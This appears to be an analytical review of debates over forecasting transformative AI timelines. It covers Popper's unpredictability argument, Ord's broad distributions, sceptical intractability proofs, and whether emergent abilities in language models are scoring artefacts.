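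By late 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were forecasting capability, though without numbers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it a transformative technology. This is less of a change than it sounds, because *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) had already counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a faster way to test new drugs.

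Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, to get early warning of a change. This is a sensible way to work without a timeline, but because they give no dates or odds, nobody can say how wrong they would be if an agent wrote an acceptable paper next year.

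### Whether anyone can predict a discovery

If it were impossible in principle to predict the growth of knowledge, better data would not make AI timelines reliable. The philosopher Karl Popper argued for this impossibility in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against Marxism and other theories that claim to have found laws of history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) sets out the steps of his argument. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, but no one can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow. Therefore no one can predict the course of history. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to lead to mass starvation and could not have known how much people would later learn about producing food.

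*Can we predict the future course of history?* explains that Popper thought economists could predict what will happen under stated conditions, and ruled out only predictions of social developments that new knowledge may influence. The arrival of AGI is such a development, so his conclusion rules out predicting when it will arrive as well as how it will be designed.

Popper's reasoning, however, supports only the part about the design. Anyone who could describe the successor to today's language models in enough detail to build it would already have invented it, but someone could predict when it will arrive without knowing its design. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* points out that some people early in the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels without saying what improvements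 would lower it. The Mises Wire article also objects that Popper's key premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, then nobody can have it now, but people can still correctly predict what others will come to accept.

Evidence from outside the laboratory may also help predict when discoveries will come. Marcuse's *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (1959) argues against Popper that science has changed history only where it met a society's needs and capabilities, and that observers can follow those needs and capabilities as trends. If so, the money and talent going into AI are some evidence of the timing of discoveries, even if they don't show what the discoveries will be.

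A weaker version of Popper's argument still holds. If AGI depends on ideas that no one has had yet, forecasters can't count them, and any date that depends on their number is partly a guess. Sempere suspects that the true account of AI's future is not among the hypotheses people are considering, and notes that observers generally failed to foresee the rise of large language models. Unlike Popper's original argument, which rests on logic, this weaker version is a claim about AI that evidence can support or weaken. Sempere also warns against replacing probabilities with something like scenario planning, which may assume even more strongly that planners know roughly what is coming.

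### Knowing the outcome but not the date

People can sometimes foresee an invention without being able to predict when it will arrive. The physicist Leo Szilard was the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and in 1939 he wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have predicted that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use this example in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people can know that smarter-than-human AI would be lethally dangerous, but they class its arrival date as a "hard call" that they don't pretend to be able to make.

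Yudkowsky and Soares take almost the opposite position to Cowen's. Cowen expects upheaval, probably soon, but thinks no one can foresee its consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to foresee the most important consequence but decline to say when it will come. Their position is coherent, since an engineer can know that a corroding cable will eventually snap without knowing the year. But the engineer has a tested theory of metal. Yudkowsky and Soares need an equally strong argument about how advanced AI would behave, and the difficulty of predicting dates doesn't provide one.

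Between 2021 and 2023, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033. People who believe the date is unknowable cite these revisions as evidence, but the revisions show only that the forecasters were unreliable. Forecasters who use evidence well should move their dates later about as often as earlier. Two large revisions in the same direction suggest that these forecasters had been too slow to believe the trends, a bias they could correct.

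Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humanity should act soon, because it may get no clearer warning. This advice depends on a rough probability of their own, since it makes sense only if the chance of an early arrival is too large to ignore.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander answered Cowen within weeks in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander complained that people had reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, treating "nobody knows when" as if it meant "not for a long time".

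Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and nobody would find that comforting. There is no record of such visits, so calling these disasters rare wouldn't help. People could get almost any answer by choosing the comparison. For example, none of about a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity, but according to Alexander, each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance wouldn't help either, because the list could be extended at will and its entries are not equally likely.

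Cowen also gives a separate reason for going ahead with AI. Some object that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and he replies that staying on the ground is not an option. He argues that the long calm Americans have enjoyed is ending anyway, and that AI at least offers large benefits and may prolong American leadership. But this argument also depends on forecasts. Cowen writes that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, which he cannot know if the consequences are as unforeseeable as he says. Aryeh Englander raised a similar problem in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which holds that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. They also recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. Englander's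 point implies that these policies should also be good enough if the risk is high.

Alexander writes that anyone who knows nothing at all about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but this rule gives implausible results for dates. It assigns 50% to both "transformative AI will arrive by 2036" and "transformative AI will arrive by 2046", which leaves no chance that it will arrive in the ten years between. To produce a timeline, a forecaster has to add some information, such as a trend or a comparison with other technologies, and then defend it.

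### Bets and ranges

Defenders of numerical forecasts also reply that people's actions reveal what odds they accept, an argument that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Suppose a government can spend £2 billion on retraining workers. If transformative AI arrives within ten years, the programme will avoid £10 billion of losses, and if not, it will achieve nothing. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of arrival is above 20%. A minister who thinks the odds are unknowable still has to approve or reject the programme. Approving it means acting as if the chance were above 20%, and rejecting it to save money means acting as if the chance were lower.

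This is true, but the decision shows only whether the minister puts the probability above or below 20%, not that the minister has, or ought to have, an exact figure in mind. The theory of imprecise probabilities lets people hold a range instead. For example, a ticket might pay £1 if transformative AI arrives within ten years. Someone with a single probability of 30% will buy it at any price below 30p and sell it at any price above. Someone whose range is 5% to 60% will buy below 5p, sell above 60p, and need not trade at prices in between.

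Even a range this wide can settle some decisions. The table compares the retraining programme with a much cheaper emergency plan. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided if AI arrives within ten years | Average saving at 5% | Average saving at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | £10 million | £500 million | £25 million | £300 million |
| Retraining programme | £2 billion | £10 billion | £0.5 billion | £6 billion |

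The emergency plan is worth its cost even at 5%, so a minister can approve it without a better forecast. The retraining programme loses £1.5 billion on average at 5% and gains £4 billion at 60%, so the range doesn't settle whether to approve it. A forecaster would only have to show whether the chance is above or below 20% to settle that.

If nobody can narrow the range, the minister needs another rule. *Knightian Uncertainty* discusses maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Maximin favours retraining, because a £2 billion bill is better than a £10 billion loss. But it would still favour retraining at a cost of £9 billion, which would be a bad bargain even if the chance of arrival were 60%. A milder rule calculates each option's average loss at the probability in the range that is worst for that option, then picks the option with the smallest loss. In this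 example, that means acting as if the chance were 60%, so the minister still uses a single number.

The philosopher Adam Elga has pointed out another problem with ranges. Suppose one bet wins £15 if transformative AI arrives within ten years and loses £12 if it doesn't, and another wins £15 if it doesn't and loses £12 if it does. For someone whose range is 5% to 60%, either bet could lose money on average, so they may decline each as it comes up. But taking both would earn £3 whatever happens. People who use ranges therefore have to consider their decisions together, which a government with many departments may find hard.

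Giving a range is still the best answer to the betting reply, because it lets people act without inventing a precise number. But Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask where the 5% and the 60% came from.

### Two ways of reporting a belief

Part of the dispute is about what a stated probability should include. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes two conventions in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*. People who follow "inside view norms" report what their model of the world implies, while those who follow "Knightian norms" first adjust for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify. Under Knightian norms, someone who cannot imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still put the chance of cooperation at 10% or 30%.

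People who use different conventions tend to argue about the number. One person says there is a 90% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, the other replies that nobody can predict the future with such confidence, and they never discuss the reasons for the estimate. Ngo writes that this kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky. He advises people to describe their models instead, for example by saying that they see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. A forecaster of timelines could say that AI will manage year-long tasks by 2029 if the trend continues and no new obstacle appears, and let listeners judge how likely those conditions are.

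Ngo thinks the clearest report under Knightian norms would divide a belief into shares for true, false and unassigned. A belief that transformative AI will arrive within ten years might be 5% true, 40% false and 55% unassigned, which gives the same limits as the range from 5% to 60%. Ngo observes that in practice people add the unassigned share to whichever side they think doesn't have the burden of proof. Given the same beliefs, someone who thinks an early arrival needs proving will then say 5%, and someone who thinks a long delay needs proving will say 60%. The safe uncertainty fallacy, applied to dates, is to add the whole unassigned share to "not soon" without giving a reason.

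Even with better reporting, forecasters would have to decide how large the unassigned share should be. Ngo suggests judging it by the kind of evidence behind a model, such as how long people have worked on the subject and how many successful predictions they have made. By that standard, a forecast of next year's time horizons, which draws on years of measurements, should leave much less unassigned than a forecast of AI's effect on civilisation.

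## The case that transformative AI is neither certain nor impossible

Forecasters who spread their probability over a wide range of dates disagree both with people who are almost certain transformative AI will arrive within a few years and with people who are sure present methods cannot produce it. Both kinds of confidence depend on knowing what training can and cannot produce.

### Almost certainly by 2030

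Amodei has made the best-known statement of near-certainty. In January 2025 he thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later, in a statement on Anthropic's website, he predicted that AI's capabilities would resemble those of a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (Kahn, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* that Amodei compared each large AI cluster to 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

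A defender of this confidence can point to several routes to transformative AI. METR's trend in task length might continue, AI might speed up AI research, or a new method might replace language models. If there were four independent routes, each with a 50% chance of succeeding by 2030, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would succeed.

But the routes are not independent, because they all need chips, electricity, investors and governments that let the work go on. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Amodei himself was calling on developers to slow the race to build the most advanced models, because they might otherwise lose control of them. If developers took this advice, transformative AI could arrive after 2030 even if they were technically able to build it sooner.

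In a July 2026 interview, Ord observed that even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to AGI. AI keeps passing tests that once looked like the last obstacle, but this doesn't show how many obstacles remain.

The head of an AI company sees new models before the public does, which might justify some extra confidence, though more in a forecast for next year than in one for 2030. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. This suggests that inside information doesn't settle the question.

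Amodei may well be right about 2030. METR's measurements rose quickly through 2025 and 2026, and a forecast of 50% or 60% would be much easier to defend than "almost certainly". To justify 95%, a forecaster would have to know which abilities further training will produce, and Amodei has openly acknowledged that nobody understands the models well enough for that.

### LeCun and the missing world model

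LeCun thinks large language models are a dead end, and he left Meta to build an alternative at a startup called AMI, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In a lecture in Paris in September 2026, he called them very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy.

In LeCun's view, large language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how the world works that lets a system predict the results of its actions. A system with a good world model can plan by trying out possible actions in the model, comparing the predicted results and choosing the best sequence. For example, a robot could work out that pulling a tablecloth would bring down the glasses on it, without having to try it. LeCun's design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, is meant to learn such a representation instead of learning which word comes next.

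He supports this with a comparison reported in Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion pieces of text at three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and at two megabytes a second the child's eyes have sent the brain about 115 terabytes, almost twice as much, nearly all of it about the physical world.

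Comparing the amount of data in vision and text shows how much experience text leaves out, but it is weak evidence about what AI can learn. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so a terabyte of it contains much less new information than a terabyte of text. And children who are blind from birth still learn to reason and plan.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they imply. An argument might imply that no computer could do the task, that any computer would take impossibly long, that the network cannot represent the solution, or that it cannot learn the solution from a feasible amount of data. Theorems suggest that a large enough network can represent a world model, so LeCun's argument is best understood as a claim about learning,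 which nobody has proved.

To establish his claim, LeCun would need a theory of what a network can learn from a given kind of training, and no such theory exists. Astra's results in the unfamiliar game worlds of ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against the claim, although a supporter could answer that these worlds are far simpler than a kitchen. Even if LeCun is right, Alexander's point about new approaches still applies, because a replacement for language models might come soon.

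### A proof that AI cannot learn to be human-like

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They offer a mathematical proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰.

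They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of a random guess, and ε is a small margin. If a person might react in two out of a hundred possible ways, guessing succeeds 2% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better than that. Her method also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

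The proof links her task to a puzzle that computer scientists already knew to be intractable. A solver receives examples that each pair a string of zeros and ones with a single digit, and must determine whether some short program predicts the digit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would exist, and if it didn't, none would. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia cannot have a fast learning method.

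Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They regard today's systems as "decoys" that seem human only because people test them too gently.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task as learning from examples of human behaviour, but their proof allows the examples to come from almost any source, including one designed to be unlearnable. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on such examples, so it need not solve the puzzle. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s.

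Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would rule out things computers already do. The proof would apply unchanged if the examples were labeled photographs from ImageNet, a well-known image collection, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The proof would also imply that no computer can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

Repairing the proof would be hard. Someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically, then show that it is unlearnable even by methods that suit it, as some neural networks suit images. Showing that parts of human behaviour are unlearnable isn't enough. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but an AI can be very capable without doing so. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and it may still be too hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues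 are right that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If physical processes on Earth produced human beings, and producing them is intractable, then either something exponentially unlikely happened here or a widely believed assumption of computer science is false. This makes strict intractability hard to believe. But it gives little indication of how much time or computation would be needed, since evolution had billions of years and a whole planet.

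Even if the proof were sound, it would matter less for forecasts of transformative AI than it seems to, because it concerns machines that behave as people do. A system could double the rate of scientific progress while behaving nothing like a person. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that no one can perfectly model the human brain and nervous system. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) makes a similar point in reply, that a perfect model may not be necessary, and adds that the limits of today's mathematics may not be permanent.

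### Limits that nobody can name

A sceptic can suspect that a limit exists even without proof of one. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, took this position in March 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025), he wrote that he would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they had improved only in ordinary ways after five. He considered both extremes unlikely but wanted people to take both seriously.

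Carlini argues against the sceptics that no known law limits language models in the way that physics rules out reaching the Moon by tower or hot-air balloon. Critics have proposed limits that models later passed. One was that a model could never do better than the examples it learned from, but models trained on chess games between weak players played better than any of those players. Carlini had made such mistakes himself. Around 2021 he was fairly certain that predicting the next word would never give a model an internal picture of the world, and he thought of language models as toys.

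He uses the American space programme to argue against the optimists. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1% in 1958. It grew tenfold in the next three years and fourfold in the four after that. The share then halved within five years and never recovered, though someone extending the earlier trend would have expected bases on the Moon. Spending on the most expensive language model rose from tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 to tens of millions five years later, and that growth could also end for reasons unrelated to what is technically possible.

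Carlini suspected that something fundamental would eventually stop exponential growth but had "no earthly idea" what. He was also unsure who had the burden of proof. Anyone who promises a machine that can do everything should offer some evidence, but so should anyone who insists that a trend is about to stop after it has held through a millionfold increase in scale.

Carlini's uncertainty was reasonable in March 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had just proved only slightly better than GPT-4. The evidence since then, including METR's time horizons, favours continued growth in capability. Someone who took his advice should by now have narrowed their error bars at the pessimistic end, at least for the next few years.

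### Ord's argument for a broad distribution

Ord's *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, turns this attitude into an argument about probabilities, starting from the disagreement among experts. Amodei was almost certain of a "country of geniuses" by 2030, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. A large gap remains even though both sides have responded to evidence. "Long timelines", for example, once meant that there was no sign of AGI within 30 years, and now often means 10 or 20 years.

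When two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time. A forecaster who gives a narrow range of dates puts almost no weight on that possibility. AI experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

Ord then points out that most experts are individually uncertain. Even Kokotajlo's 80% interval spans more than 20 years. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra each gave a probability distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The medians were far apart, but the distributions had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Epoch AI's collection of leading forecasts from that year contained none with an 80% interval shorter than 50 years.

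These two kinds of uncertainty add up. If a reader gives several forecasters equal weight, the variance of the combined forecast (the square of its standard deviation, a measure of spread) is

average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of their means

Suppose one forecast centres on 2030 with a standard deviation of three years, and another centres on 2045 with a standard deviation of eight. If the two are weighted equally, the combined forecast centres on mid-2037. Its variance is the average of the two variances (36.5) plus the variance between the two centres (56.25), which gives a standard deviation of 9.6 years, larger than that of either forecast alone.

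Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to a hundred years. The table shows the probability of arrival in each year, calculated from his figures, if it has not happened before then.

| Period | Probability of arrival | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2029 | 10% | 3.5% |
| 2029–2031 | 10% | 5.7% |
| 2031–2038 | 30% | 6.5% |
| 2038–2126 | 40% | 1.8% |
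| After 2126 | 10% | – |

The yearly chance rises until the 2030s and then falls to less than a third of its peak. Ord's interview helps explain the fall. Companies have increased computing power partly by spending more and by diverting chips from other uses, which cannot go on indefinitely. If this growth hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may need ideas that nobody has yet. Ord also notes that the recent leaps came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. An AI might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés to learn that business in the same way.

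The argument from disagreement is a good reason to reject narrow forecasts, but Ord's particular numbers don't follow from it. They come from his judgement about how soon present methods will stop yielding progress.

### What a missed date should change

A broad distribution still has to change as time passes. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term. Suppose the term ends in January 2029 without it, and nothing else has changed his mind. The remaining 72% must now count as 100%, so he has to divide the figure for each later period by 0.72:

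- Next term: 35/72 = 49%
- The term after that: 13/72 = 18%
- Later: 24/72 = 33%

The chance for the next term has gone up, even though an early forecast has just failed to come true. The median moves from 2030 to early 2033. Kokotajlo's median was about four years away in early 2026, and it would again be about four years away in January 2029. The later date would follow from the original forecast without any change of view, though critics could easily mock a date that keeps receding.

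Missed dates should also change how much people trust each forecaster. Suppose a minister gives equal weight to two advisers, one of whom puts a 50% chance on transformative AI by the end of 2030 and the other 10%. The minister's own probability is then 30%. By Bayes' rule, each adviser's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that the adviser gave to what actually happened. If 2030 passes without the event, the calculation is

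0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the first adviser

0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the second

Dividing by the total of 0.70 gives the first adviser 36% of the weight and the second 64%. The shift is modest because the first adviser had put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at only 50%. If that adviser had said 95%, their weight would have dropped from 50% to about 5%. If transformative AI did arrive by 2030, the weight of the adviser who had said 50% would rise to 83%, and anyone who had called it impossible would have no weight left.

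### Objections to wide distributions

A wide forecast can score worse than a narrower one, despite the objection that hardly anything could prove it wrong. Transformative AI could arrive in 2030 or in 2120, for example, and either date would fall within Ord's 80% interval. The next table compares three forecasts of the probability that it arrives by 2031, scored with the logarithmic penalty (lower is better). The 20% is Ord's figure, and the other two are invented.

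| Stated chance of arrival by 2031 | Penalty if it arrives | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who said 20% comes second either way and avoids a disastrous penalty. If the evidence justifies 20%, this forecaster has the lowest penalty on average, but one event cannot show whether it does. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts for checking anyone's calibration.

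A wide forecast is much easier to test when forecasters state in advance what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should revise them if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Carlini likewise asks sceptics to write down now which achievement would convince them they were wrong.

Another objection to deferring to experts is that many of them study the same METR chart and read one another's work, so their opinions are not separate pieces of evidence. If the errors of ten forecasters had a correlation of 0.7, averaging their estimates would be no more accurate than averaging about 1.4 independent ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats agreement among forecasters as proof. Ord's argument relies instead on their disagreement, which is more striking because they share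 so much evidence.

Double counting can still distort a broad forecast. If experts have already widened their forecasts out of respect for their colleagues' views, a reader who combines those forecasts counts the same views twice, and the result may be too wide. It would help if experts published what they thought before deferring to anyone. The choice of experts matters too, because people who expect nothing dramatic from AI seldom publish a timeline, so a combination of published timelines leaves most of them out.

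The most damaging objection is that a wide distribution depends on a prior, the assumptions a forecaster makes before looking at the evidence, and no data about today's models can settle which prior is right. Ord's median is 12 years from 2026. With that median, Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that Alexander used for the wait for a new approach, puts the end of the 80% interval 108 years away. Another common choice, the lognormal curve, is symmetrical when time is measured in ratios. If it has the same median and also matches Ord's 10% chance within three years, the interval ends after 48 years.

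The far end of the interval has little effect on present decisions, but the choice of prior also changes the near end. Lindy's law gives a 29% chance of arrival within five years, and the lognormal curve gives 21%. Forecasters can show this dependence by publishing results under several priors, and can check whether the same plan is best under each.

### Hedging and long projects

Ord warns politicians not to treat uncertainty as permission to pick a convenient date, a mistake that resembles the safe uncertainty fallacy. He imagines a town near a volcano where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten or more. The experts may not agree before the volcano erupts, so the mayor should prepare for both possibilities. The town needs an evacuation plan, because there may be no time for anything else, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava.

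Governments should hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it. But Ord also defends projects that take years to pay off. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, so it is the better choice if it would otherwise do at least 1.25 times as much good as the best quick alternative. Under Lindy's law, the book would keep 71% of its value and need to do 1.4 times as much good. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, it would keep slightly less than half and need to do a little over twice as much. A five-year project that would otherwise do three times as much good as the quick alternative is the better choice on all three timelines.

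This calculation leaves out how few people work on AI safety and governance now. An extra person may therefore achieve more today than later, and Ord accepts that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. A long project also has to suit conditions that nobody can predict. By 2035, the leading companies, the American government and the balance of chip production between China and the West may be different. Ord concludes that plans for late arrival should not depend heavily on whoever is in charge today.

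Some who accept broad timelines still argue that most people should prepare for an early arrival, because such work usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work designed for a late arrival is often useless if AI comes early. Ord replies that people can specialise, as long as someone is preparing for each plausible date. In his view, those who can achieve something now should do so, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it. He thinks governments still pay too little attention to early arrival, while people who work on AI safety may be neglecting later dates.

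## Whether falling training loss predicts what a model can do

Training loss follows a more regular trend than almost anything else AI forecasters measure, but it only shows how well a model predicts the next word. Forecasting capability also requires knowing how loss relates to what the model can do. Forecasters who extend trends think this relationship is regular enough to rely on. Critics of numerical forecasts can answer that the surprises come from this relationship, and in 2022 the evidence seemed to favour them.

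### Abilities that appeared suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay at the level of guessing as models grow, then rise sharply. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights did no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

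Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which has a similar design but three times as many weights, later did better than chance. Neither the flat scores across GPT-3 model sizes nor OpenAI's explanation would have led a forecaster to expect this improvement.

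Wei and colleagues also noticed a possible flaw in the evidence. On six of the tasks, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer rose steadily with size, even among small models whose scores had not changed.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer consists of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and counts as correct only if all 30 are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, regardless of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is

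p³⁰ = e^(−30 × loss)

because the loss on a token is −ln p. The table shows what happens as p improves.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 55% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the success rate barely changes at first and then rises sharply. On a 100-question test, the model in the first row has an 88% chance of scoring zero, so a researcher would probably conclude that it lacks the ability.

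Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The team also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

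The jump is still real for a user, because a sum with three wrong digits is useless. But a forecaster who tracks the error per token could predict it. If that error has halved from 20% to 10%, and the forecaster expects it to halve twice more, they can predict success rates of 21% and then 47% while the current rate is only 4%.

### Jumps that remain under other scoring rules

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) think this explanation goes too far. A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000, so scoring by the number of correct digits may reward answers that merely look right. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted some results on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look gentle.

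*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence against the explanation. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which used exam questions and school mathematics problems, all three models stayed at chance until the loss had dropped to about 2.2. For the two exam tests, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option. That probability can rise by any small amount, but it also stayed flat until the loss reached the same point.

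A forecaster who had only seen models with a loss above 2.2 would have had no trend to extend on those four tests. A loss of 2.2 can't serve as a general warning sign, because loss depends on the training text and how developers split it into tokens.

Multiple-choice results are also hard to predict because the wrong options matter as much as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong option 1%. A larger model might give them 4% and 5%, and so choose the wrong option despite giving the right one a higher probability than before. For about 90% of the questions in one science test, the logarithm of the correct option's probability closely tracked the computing power used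 in training (a correlation above 0.75). When the researchers measured that probability relative to the other options, the share fell to 40%. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with a continuous score did not restore the close correlation, although the 2023 paper had used the same kind of score to smooth out jumps.

By November 2026 the dispute had largely ended in a compromise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps, but others also appear in continuous measures and inside models during training.

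### The role of chance

Two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can also end up with different abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied how much the random starting weights matter. They trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of sets of starting weights, then tested them on longer sums than any they had seen. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the starting weights.

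Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model with half a billion weights. They reset its final layers to random values 80 times and trained each version further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. A model three times as large learned the format every time. The smaller model's versions also fell into two groups on a continuous measure, so strict scoring did not cause the split.

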